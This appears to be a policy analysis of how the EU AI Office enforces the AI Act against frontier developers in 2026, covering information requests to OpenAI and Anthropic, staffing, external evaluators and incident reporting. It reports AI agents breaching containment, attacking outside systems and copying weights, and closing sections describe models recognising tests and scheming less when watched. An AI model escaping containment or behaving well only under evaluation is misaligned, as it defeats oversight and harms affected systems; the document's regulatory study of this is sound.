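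The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The phrase comes from EU competition law, which separates simple requests from binding decisions. The AI Act does not make this distinction, but Euractiv describes a similar sequence, in which the Commission would send a second request if a company did not reply, and only then consider a fine. The AI Office therefore seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires. This takes some extra time, but a fine would be easier to defend in court if the company had already ignored a warning.

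Around the same time, the AI Office set up other ways to gather information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

### The recall warning

On 11 September, the day the researchers published their account of the RubyGems case, a journalist at the Commission's daily briefing asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that developers reduce risks and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen, who quotes the remarks from the news agency AFP, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

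The warning was a statement to the press, with no legal effect. The best-known incident was the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web. The Commission could not take an unreleased model off the EU market. It could have restricted OpenAI's commercial models, but only by showing that they posed a similar risk or that OpenAI had failed in its duties for them. Regnier would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

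Still, pressure on companies was growing. Current and former employees had spoken publicly about the risks of poorly controlled AI. Anthropic's chief executive had called for coordination, and on the weekend after Regnier's remarks, the heads of leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to do more on safety. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of what it calls misalignment, meaning unexpected actions by its models, and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission was in contact with OpenAI and other developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models.

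OpenAI promised a disclosure framework on 5 September, when it confirmed the wiki incident. The recall warning came six days later, so it did not prompt the promise. It is harder to tell whether the AI Office's private contacts contributed, because reporters and outside researchers had forced much of the disclosure, and the American government and OpenAI's customers had their own reasons to ask questions.

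### The special meeting of 9 October

The Commission then brought in its scientific panel. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting on three subjects, which the European Commission lists on the panel's page:

- incidents in which developers lost control of models;
- the "monitorability" of models, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

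The second subject matters because developers rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes down while it works. Küsters argues that this offers little practical protection. A reviewer who reads the record of one task may spot a plan to break out, but the developer needs a system that raises an alarm in time across millions of tasks.

Virkkunen opened the meeting with the fullest official account so far of the August requests. Constantin reports that the requests covered three topics, the first of which was security, including the containment of models. When Virkkunen described the security questions to Euractiv in August, she spoke mainly of theft and did not mention containment. By October, containment was the most important detail, because both July disclosures concerned models that had got out of a test.

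On the same day, dpa-AFX's news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (2026) said that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. Virkkunen spoke about the requests again on 14 October, at the International AI Summit in Dublin. The speech mentioned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, but named no company. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen added that the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules.

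Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic that morning. It reported that both had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had sent formal requests because it found those documents insufficient. If so, the Office used its formal powers only when dialogue fell short, as the Commission had said it would. Euronews did not report what was missing from the documents.

### What the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic

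On 25 November, in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission itself named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of further questions. The companies had to report all instances in which their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The panel had contributed questions after its October meeting.

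According to the news outlet Rapporteur, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That was one of the subjects of the panel's special meeting, so the question may have come from the experts.

The number and dates of these requests are uncertain. Stanciuc places them in October. Rapporteur referred in November to "additional" information, and the Commission says the panel contributed after 9 October. The simplest reading is that the AI Office sent each company a first request by early October and a second later that autumn, with the panel's help.

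The demand for "all instances" is the most important part. Before the demand, the AI Office had learned of incidents one at a time, when a company chose to report one or an outsider found one. OpenAI and Anthropic each had to supply a complete list. If either leaves out a case that later comes to light, the Commission can seek a fine for an incomplete answer without having to prove that the company should have reported the case when it happened.

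The question about effects in the EU helps to establish why a European regulator should be involved. The wiki from Graz gives the Commission at least one European case. In an open letter to EU leaders, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, go further and assert that AI systems attacked European IT systems during loss-of-control incidents. They urge the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, according to Uuk. The researcher Stuart Russell and two MEPs joined the letter.

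The panel's role has been advisory. It has two stronger options, an alert, which needs a simple majority of members, and its own information request, which needs the approval of at least a third (20 if all 60 seats are filled), according to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission has described the panel only as contributing to the AI Office's requests, and neither the Commission nor the panel has announced an alert.

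The panel is otherwise still getting started. Its members met in person for the first time on 23 November, when the AI Office briefed them on its enforcement. They also discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The experts were therefore helping to question two companies about specific incidents before they had settled how to study the risks in general. That order makes sense in an emergency, but it means the panel could not yet offer the AI Office an agreed method for judging the companies' answers.

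### Formal proceedings in December or January?

Most recently, Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open proceedings in December, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies, as Stanciuc reported on 6 December. The companies did not immediately comment.

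The spokesperson confirmed on the record that both companies have answered. The reports of further action rely on anonymous sources, and the Commission could still decide against opening proceedings. An insider may also leak a plan in order to press a company into offering more, or to make it harder for colleagues to back down.

Opening proceedings would add little to the AI Office's investigative powers, but it would show that the Commission was considering a fine. It would also require the Commission to decide how the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. Lawmakers and lawyers were divided on that question in September (MLex, 2026).

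The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act against the social network X offers a rough comparison for speed. The Commission sent X a first request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings about two months later and imposed a fine in December 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic received their first formal requests shortly before 9 October, opening proceedings in December would mean a similar gap between request and proceedings. The Bloomberg report came 136 days after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 12 of those days.

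### Powers with no known use

As of 6 December 2026, the only formal power the Commission is publicly known to have used against a frontier developer is the power to request information. It has not announced a compelled evaluation under Article 92, an order to reduce a risk, a restriction or recall of a model, interim measures, binding commitments from a developer, or a fine.

None of these steps has probably happened in secret with OpenAI or Anthropic, because the spokesperson used the word "only". The evidence is weaker for other developers because it is mainly the Commission's silence. A fine or a recall would be hard to hide from investors and customers, but the Commission could carry out an evaluation without announcing it. It would have to consult the AI Board before an evaluation. Uuk's account of the Board's 18 November meeting mentions a review of technological developments but no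 such consultation, although the Commission might leave a confidential item out of a public summary.

The Commission has also not published the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, so only it and the companies know how many containment breaches the replies list and whether any are still unknown to the public.

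## Does the AI Office have enough staff, money and expertise?

By early December 2026, the AI Office was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly preparing proceedings against both, and following up on questions it had sent to more than 30 companies. Published figures for how many people do this work range from 36 to more than 140.

### Counting the staff

The highest figure covers the whole Office. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Virkkunen replied in June that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

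Many of the other 100 staff do not work on enforcement. According to EUbusiness, the Office also has units that fund research in AI and robotics, coordinate the EU's AI strategy and promote uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. Enforcement falls mainly to the AI Safety unit and the AI Regulation and Compliance unit. Virkkunen's reported answer does not include the compliance unit's size, so the number of people enforcing the Act is somewhere between 40 and 140.

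The figure of 36 comes from the press. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave it as the size of the "evaluation unit", which is probably the safety unit under another name. The count may be older than Virkkunen's. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), an article on a Czech website, reports an open letter in which eight think tanks asked the Commission to go from 36 people to 160 by 2030. Months before Virkkunen's answer, Christoph had found the same target in a report by the think tank Pour Demain. In late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That is the best current figure for the unit, but it leaves out the lawyers who would run a case.

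### What the new posts are for

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office was taking on 38 more people to monitor AI companies. The Commission's financial statement for the Digital Omnibus, in a document from the Council of the EU, gives the same number for a different job, so the hires probably won't nearly double the safety unit's staff.

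The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for many more AI systems. The Commission estimated in November 2025 that this would take 53 full-time staff, and planned to move 15 from other work and recruit 38. It said existing staff levels were "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". If these recruits are the 38 that McNeil refers to, they will mostly help the Office keep up with its new duties for systems and will add little to its supervision of models.

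Even 53 may be too few, because the Commission made its estimate before the Parliament and the Council finished amending the proposal. The final law widened the Office's remit further and lets it carry out on-site inspections, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law requires the Commission to give the Office "adequate" resources but does not give a number.

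More posts may follow in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call that closed in September, estimates about 40 openings for enforcement staff over the year, across the safety and compliance units. The Commission wants technology specialists, legal officers, operations staff and paralegals. The call depends on the 2027 budget, and the Commission may postpone or cancel it. Some of the 40 could be the same posts as the 38, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

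These sums are small by the standards of the industry. The Commission budgeted about €4.1 million for the Omnibus tasks in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. It expected to pay €4.858 million in 2027 for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts, which is about €101,000 each. At that rate, going from 40 people to the think tanks' 160 would cost:

120 × €101,000 ≈ €12.1 million a year

The EU can afford a bigger office, even with the added expense of computing power and outside testers. However, the Commission is paying for the Omnibus posts out of the Digital Europe Programme, and in 2027 the money comes from a budget line for AI. Enforcement therefore competes for money with the EU's efforts to promote AI, and many governments now care more about promotion.

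### Why recruitment is slow

The AI Office seems to have had trouble filling the posts it has money for. In autumn 2025, it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to at least 160. The following June, Virkkunen put the number at "more than 140", so the Office seems to have fallen well short of its target.

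Pay is an obstacle to hiring. Recent vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading developers can earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to compete. By contrast, the UK government lets its AI Security Institute pay above normal civil service rates.

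The speed of hiring may matter as much, and the Commission could do more about it. Uuk told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited months for an answer. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the head of the safety unit were both still vacant the following autumn. The Office has since appointed the adviser. In July 2026, weeks before the rules that made the Office's new work on AI systems necessary took effect, the European Commission (2026) advertised for an administrative assistant who might help to organise recruitment for that work.

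Applicants for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard EU selection test. The citizenship requirement alone rules out most of the people who have built or tested frontier models in California and many of those in London. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small and that people in demand often left for the United States.

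New recruits start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of up to six years. According to another vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), time worked at any EU institution generally counts towards that limit. Specialists who joined on such contracts in 2024 will have to leave in 2030 unless they find a permanent post. Losing them would weaken the AI Office, because it takes a regulator years to learn how each developer works.

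The Office has still made some strong appointments. Early recruits to its safety unit included Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. But at least two staff left for the UK institute in 2025. In a unit of 40, losing two or three experienced testers could delay an evaluation.

### How much work is there?

The Commission has not published how long its supervisory tasks take or how many models it supervises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have all signed the Code's safety chapter and train large models. Adding Meta and several Chinese developers gives a rough estimate of 12 providers with systemic-risk models.

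If each of the 12 releases two new models a year and updates the report on its best model every six months, that makes 24 new Model Reports and 24 updates a year. Four incidents involving OpenAI or Anthropic became public between mid-July and mid-September 2026, a rate of about 24 a year. The table also assumes two rounds of questions to 30 companies, four evaluations and two sets of formal proceedings. The time for each task is a guess. One full-time employee works 42 weeks a year after holidays, training and illness.

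| Task | Number a year | Person-weeks each | Total person-weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a new Model Report | 24 | 6 | 144 | 3.4 |
| Assess an update | 24 | 2 | 48 | 1.1 |
| Follow up an incident | 24 | 4 | 96 | 2.3 |
| Analyse a reply to an information request | 60 | 2 | 120 | 2.9 |
| Evaluate a model (six people for 13 weeks) | 4 | 78 | 312 | 7.4 |
| Run formal proceedings (eight people all year) | 2 | 336 | 672 | 16.0 |
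| Total | | | 1,392 | 33.1 |

On these assumptions, the Office has just enough staff. Lawyers from the compliance unit would do much of the work on proceedings, and the Commission's Legal Service would defend any decision in court. That leaves the safety unit some time for its other duties, which include writing guidance, developing tests and supporting the scientific panel. If every task took twice as long, the work would require 66 people, and it is unclear whether the two units together have that many.

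Reading Model Reports and updates takes the least staff time. Even if each took three times as long as the table assumes, they would together occupy only about 14 people. Testing takes far more time. If the Office evaluated all 24 new models itself, that task alone would require 24 × 78 = 1,872 person-weeks, or about 45 full-time staff. The total staff needed for all tasks would rise to about 70, and two more contested cases would bring it to 86.

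The yearly average also understates the workload in the busiest weeks, because developers choose when to release their models and rivals often launch within days of each other. A serious hacking incident takes cybersecurity specialists away from reading reports or running tests. The Office had to deal with the Hugging Face breach while it was preparing its first formal requests.

In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, called for a much larger Office, with at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. After the summer's incidents, he complained that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI, according to Uuk's summary of a Politico report. The estimate above supports a large increase in staff if the Office is to test models routinely, but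 it gives less support to the idea that the Office needs 200 people to do anything useful.

### Other regulators and the developers

The UK AI Security Institute is the nearest equivalent. In August 2025, it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Almost a year later, the EU's safety unit had a little over 40 staff. "Most" were technical, which could mean anything from 21 to about 40 people, so the UK institute had perhaps two to four times as many technical staff. It also began with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, gave as the AI Office's budget, though the figures may not cover the same period or activities.

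The British institute's staff have an easier task in one respect, because they test models and do research but do not enforce a law. They do not have to turn a worrying result into a decision that would survive a court case. The institute can also hire from nearly any country for many technical roles. Unlike the institute, the AI Office can compel a developer to give it access to a model, but it has fewer people with the expertise to use that access.

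According to the European Business Review, the Commission planned to have 200 staff enforcing the Digital Services Act by the end of 2025, and promised 80 more people for the AI Act. The 200 would be eight for each of the roughly 25 very large platforms and search engines they supervise. By comparison, the AI safety unit has 40 staff for about 12 developers, or just over three each. The real difference is smaller, because the 200 includes lawyers and case handlers and the 40 mostly leaves them out.

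The Digital Services Act also makes the largest platforms pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers. Introducing one would take new legislation, but the AI Office would then not have to compete with other EU programmes for money, and the amount collected would grow with the industry. A larger team would not guarantee faster enforcement, though. The Digital Services Act case against X took more than two years from the first request for information to the fine.

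The AI Office could also share some work with the Digital Services Act team. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so both teams now have to examine OpenAI's risk assessments. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that they connect those assessments and use a common method for rating risks. That could save time on manipulation and the protection of minors, but it would help little with biological weapons or loss of control.

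It is harder to compare the AI Office with the developers, because the leading companies do not publish consistent figures for their safety staff. Any count would depend on whether it included security engineers, or the researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The companies' main advantage is that their staff have worked with a model for months before the Office sees a report on it, and can ask the people who trained it. The Office has to understand a dozen companies' models from the outside, with fewer people than a single large developer can assign to one launch.

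### Hired expertise

The Commission has tried to make up for this by buying outside help. According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, in late 2025 it awarded contracts for work on loss of control to METR, to the American testing company EquiStamp and to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. METR and EquiStamp are building tools to help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing.

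Buying tests from outside organisations is a sensible way around the recruitment rules. The Commission can pay an American organisation for a set of tests, even though it cannot hire an American researcher as an official or match a Californian salary. A test that works on one developer's model can often be adapted to another's, so the Office may get more from a good test than from several extra staff.

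ENISA adds cybersecurity skills and has been testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The lead scientific adviser can help the Office decide which tests are worth running. The scientific panel brings the widest range of knowledge, but its 60 members have other jobs. If each gave the Office ten days a year, that would be 600 working days, or about what three full-time employees work. The panel is less suited to handling cases than to judging methods and spotting what the Office has missed, as it did when it contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

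Relying on outside evaluators carries a risk because the best ones also work with the AI companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and it depends on developers for early access to their models. An evaluator in that position might soften criticism to keep its access. It is somewhat reassuring that METR publicly disclosed the limits of its o3 tests and of its November study of Anthropic.

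The developer and the Commission may also make the same mistake if they rely on the same evaluation methods. If METR's methods miss a capability when a developer uses them before release, they will probably miss it again when the Commission uses them afterwards. The Office would then believe it had an independent second opinion. The rules on experts' independence cover contracts and shared ownership, but not shared methods. The Office could reduce the risk by giving the same question to two contractors that use different methods, but the field is so small that it may struggle to find a second one.

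The Office also needs its own staff to use hired expertise well, because somebody has to decide what to test, notice when a contractor's result looks wrong and explain the finding to a judge. Virkkunen says most of the safety unit is technical, which matters because generalists would have to trust the contractor's results. The unit's strength in cybersecurity is also relevant to the incidents of summer 2026. Biology and manipulation require different knowledge, and the call for 2027 asks for specialists in both.

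With its contractors, the Office can probably read every Model Report, question any developer, follow up serious incidents and run a few evaluations a year alongside one or two contested cases. It cannot routinely test every new frontier model or pursue simultaneous cases against four or five developers, each with a large team of lawyers.

### What the Commission put off

In February 2026, the Commission already had to prioritise some of the Act's outstanding secondary legislation over the rest. In the internal note that LexisNexis describes, it ranked the procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models first. Its other priorities included the AI Office's role, the review of the compute threshold and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. It set aside work on systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice, although,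 according to the note, it might still finish some of this in 2026.

The Commission reasonably put procedural rules ahead of energy reporting. Without those rules, which were in force by 10 August, it would have had great difficulty imposing a fine that stood up in court. Delaying energy reporting does not make models more dangerous.

Postponing work on the systemic-risk criteria matters more, although the Commission can still use the criteria in the Act's annex to designate capable models that fall below the compute threshold. Secondary legislation would only specify or update those criteria, but clearer criteria would make designation easier, and training methods that need less compute are likely to produce more models that call for it. Finding these models also takes analysts' time. Neither a developer's report nor a deadline prompts the search, so a small office busy with two high-profile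 investigations will be tempted to put it off.

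## Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

Most of what the AI Office knows about a frontier model comes from the company that sells it. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain criticised this in a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about training compute and test results.

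Many regulators, including tax authorities, start from what companies and people declare. Tax authorities can compare a tax return with what employers and banks report about the same income. The AI Office has fewer other sources for checking what developers tell it, and the quality of those sources varies with the kind of fact.

| What the provider declares | Where it declares it | Who or what could contradict it |
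|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Notification and technical documentation | Hardware records; outside estimates |
| Test results | Model Report | External evaluators; the Office's own tests |
| Safeguards against misuse | Model Report | Anyone who tries to get around them |
| Protection against theft | Model Report | Security reviewers; whistleblowers |
| Incidents | Incident reports | Victims; outside researchers; whistleblowers |

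Outsiders can estimate the compute behind DeepSeek-V3 because its developer published the number of parameters and training tokens. The leading American companies usually publish neither. The Office could instead multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieved, and the training time. For 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, the result is:

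10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

A cloud company's bills would help confirm the inputs, but Article 91 lets the Commission question only the model's provider. This hardly matters for the strongest models, which are so far above the threshold that an understatement would not change their status. A developer slightly above 10^25 has more reason to understate, because it could escape the safety duties by leaving part of the training out of its count.

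False claims about safeguards against misuse are likely to be exposed, because thousands of people try to break the safeguards of every popular chatbot. Security against theft is much harder for outsiders to check. The Code's safety chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the provider decides whether it is.

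The Model Report gives the Office some evidence beyond test scores, but not much, because it need only include five random samples from each test. If the model remarks in 5% of a test's runs that it is probably being tested, the chance that five samples include at least one of these runs is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With 100 samples, it would be over 99%. The Office can ask for more samples under the Code, and should do so routinely because asking takes little effort. The provider still draws the samples, so the Office also has to trust that they are random.

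### Outside evaluators

Under the Code, independent external evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, must test a model for each systemic risk. The provider must give the evaluators adequate computing power and adequate time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, they also get the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

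If an outside team elicits much more from a model than the developer did, the Office learns that the developer's tests were weak. Whether a team can do this depends largely on how deep its access to the model is. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover risks that its answers do not show. Farrell works for Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the open letter, but evaluators who had no part in that campaign often make the same argument.

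The provider chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice in the Model Report. It must also attach the evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep an unwelcome finding out of the Model Report, although the Office could still request the finding under Article 91.

A provider can skip external evaluation in two cases. One is when it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not find one. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code does not require it to delay the release.

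The other case is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the provider must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This exemption applies risk by risk, so a provider may still skip outside tests for manipulation when a new model is much better at hacking than its predecessor. The exemption is sensible for small updates, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. The text also does not clearly prevent a provider from using an exempted model as the reference for the next one, so small gains could add up over several releases without an outside test.

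The rules on outside testing are stronger in some ways after release. The provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow the Code's rules of conduct, and it normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can publicly contradict a Model Report, which a contractor hired before the launch may be unable to do.

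### Who counts as independent?

The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. This could exclude anyone the provider pays or admit a firm that earns half its income from one developer, depending on how strictly "financial" is read.

At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* page, published with the workshop report in October, says the proposal received positive feedback along with questions and concerns. Participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

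The Office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating these models, so some of them probably have a commercial interest in how strict its requirements are. They also know best which ones an evaluator can meet. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that the workshop did not cover experts the Commission appoints under Article 92, so the scores would apply only to evaluators that developers hire.

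A scoring system would help the Office reject a Model Report that relies on a friendly or inexperienced evaluator. But strict scoring could also make it easier for a developer to say that it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none available, because fewer organisations would qualify. The Office could limit this by publishing a list of organisations that meet its standard and asking the developer which of them it had approached.

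### Incident reports

The Code gives signatories fixed deadlines when something goes wrong. Each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, except for those in the last two rows.

| Event or stage | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
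| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |
| Further reports on an unresolved incident | At least every 4 weeks after the first report |
| Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

A provider must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The first report covers the dates, the damage, the victims, the chain of events and the provider's response, but the root cause analysis can come later.

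The deadlines are short, but the provider largely controls when they start and end. A company that monitors its agents poorly may learn of a break-in weeks late and still report on time. To prevent this, the Code requires providers to look for incidents, for example in police reports, the press and social media, and to tell outsiders how to report them. The final deadline depends on when an incident counts as "resolved", meaning the provider has taken corrective measures. Until then, the provider can keep sending interim reports.

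After a near miss, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, the provider may have to update its Model Report, but it does not have to file an incident report. The Commission's autumn request to OpenAI and Anthropic for information on all containment breaches would not necessarily cover failed attempts either. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

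Incident reports can reveal a lot about how a developer controls its models, but mainly when the developer has noticed the problem and accepts that it is serious. In two of the four known cases from summer 2026, outside researchers found what OpenAI's agents had done. Victims and researchers are a good check on attacks that leave traces on other people's computers, but they can't check incidents that stay inside the company.

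### Employees, customers and the public

Only insiders can tell the Office about such incidents. The Commission opened its whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. They can stay anonymous while they write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. Follow-up questions are valuable because a first tip rarely contains everything an investigator needs.

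A whistleblower could reveal that a developer left a bad result out of its Model Report, or that managers overruled the safety team. No outside test can show either. But anonymity protects whistleblowers less when only a few colleagues knew what they reported, so they also need legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reports that the EU's Whistleblower Directive would not protect people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation until 2 August 2026. The Commission's whistleblower tool therefore operated for eight months without that protection.

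The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had warned about this gap in July 2025. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they recommended a dedicated channel that gives the same rights as national reporting channels, including response deadlines and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. The Office has built the channel, and the Directive now covers some of the other recommendations.

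A bigger problem is that most people who train and test frontier models work in the United States under American contracts, so they would find it hard to enforce a European law against their employer. California's SB 53 protects some of them, but mainly when they report within the company or to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The Code mentions non-retaliation against people who inform the authorities, but only as one example of a "healthy risk culture". An engineer in San Francisco would take a serious risk by reporting to the AI Office under their own name.

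Companies that build products on a model have a separate complaint channel. They can complain about a provider's documentation, copyright policy, training summary, incident reporting and cybersecurity, and about risk assessment for models with systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. These companies notice when documentation is missing or a model starts behaving differently, but they do not see the provider's internal tests. The European Commission requires them to identify themselves when they complain, despite the risk of retaliation.

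Members of the public can also complain. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page asks for contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. These complaints are most likely to concern visible harm, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. They could show the Office a pattern across many users, but are unlikely to expose a hidden capability.

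### How do developers' documents compare with the Code?

Researchers have compared developers' published documents with the Code and with stricter standards, although none of the comparisons below tests legal compliance. *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets passages from more than a dozen companies' safety frameworks and model documentation beside each measure in the Code's third draft, but gives no scores. It shows where at least one company had already promised something similar, which made it harder for the industry to call those measures unworkable.

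Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practice of eight developers with the Code's rules on outside evaluators, using one model from each developer, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's R1. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) makes a similar comparison with the Code's incident rules. Four of the eight developers (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had not signed the Code's safety chapter, so a gap between their practice and the Code does not show that they broke a commitment. The companies have also since replaced the models in the sample.

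*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which covered how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the sample would have scored 52%. The criteria came from risk management in safety-critical industries and are more demanding than the Code, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company meets about a third of its legal duties. Still, the researchers found that companies generally failed to set quantitative limits on the risk they would tolerate, which makes it hard for anyone to check a decision to release a model.

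All of this work grades what companies have published. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or do careful work that it never describes. The Office receives the unredacted frameworks and Model Reports, so it could make a much better comparison than any outside researcher, but it has not published one. Even a table without company names, listing how many Model Reports included an external evaluation, would show the public whether most reports relied on the exemptions.

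### What tests can miss

Suppose the Office distrusts a developer's results and repeats the tests itself with full access. It would still face two scientific problems.

One problem is under-elicitation, which means that testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. A failed test can't quite prove that a model lacks an ability, because better instructions, more attempts, extra tools or a little further training can turn a failure into a success. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network once in every 50 attempts. A tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of seeing no success, while a criminal who lets the model try 200 times has a 98% chance of getting in.

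The Code therefore requires testers to work at least as hard as the attackers they worry about. The rule is good but hard to apply before release, because nobody knows yet which tricks thousands of users will discover. The Office has an advantage if it tests some months after release, because it can use the tricks users have found by then.

The other problem is that models sometimes recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for the human baseline. Models have improved greatly since then.

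A model's ability to recognize a test matters if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models secretly broke rules or withheld information less often when their reasoning showed awareness of a test, and more often when the researchers made them less aware. A clean test result may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested.

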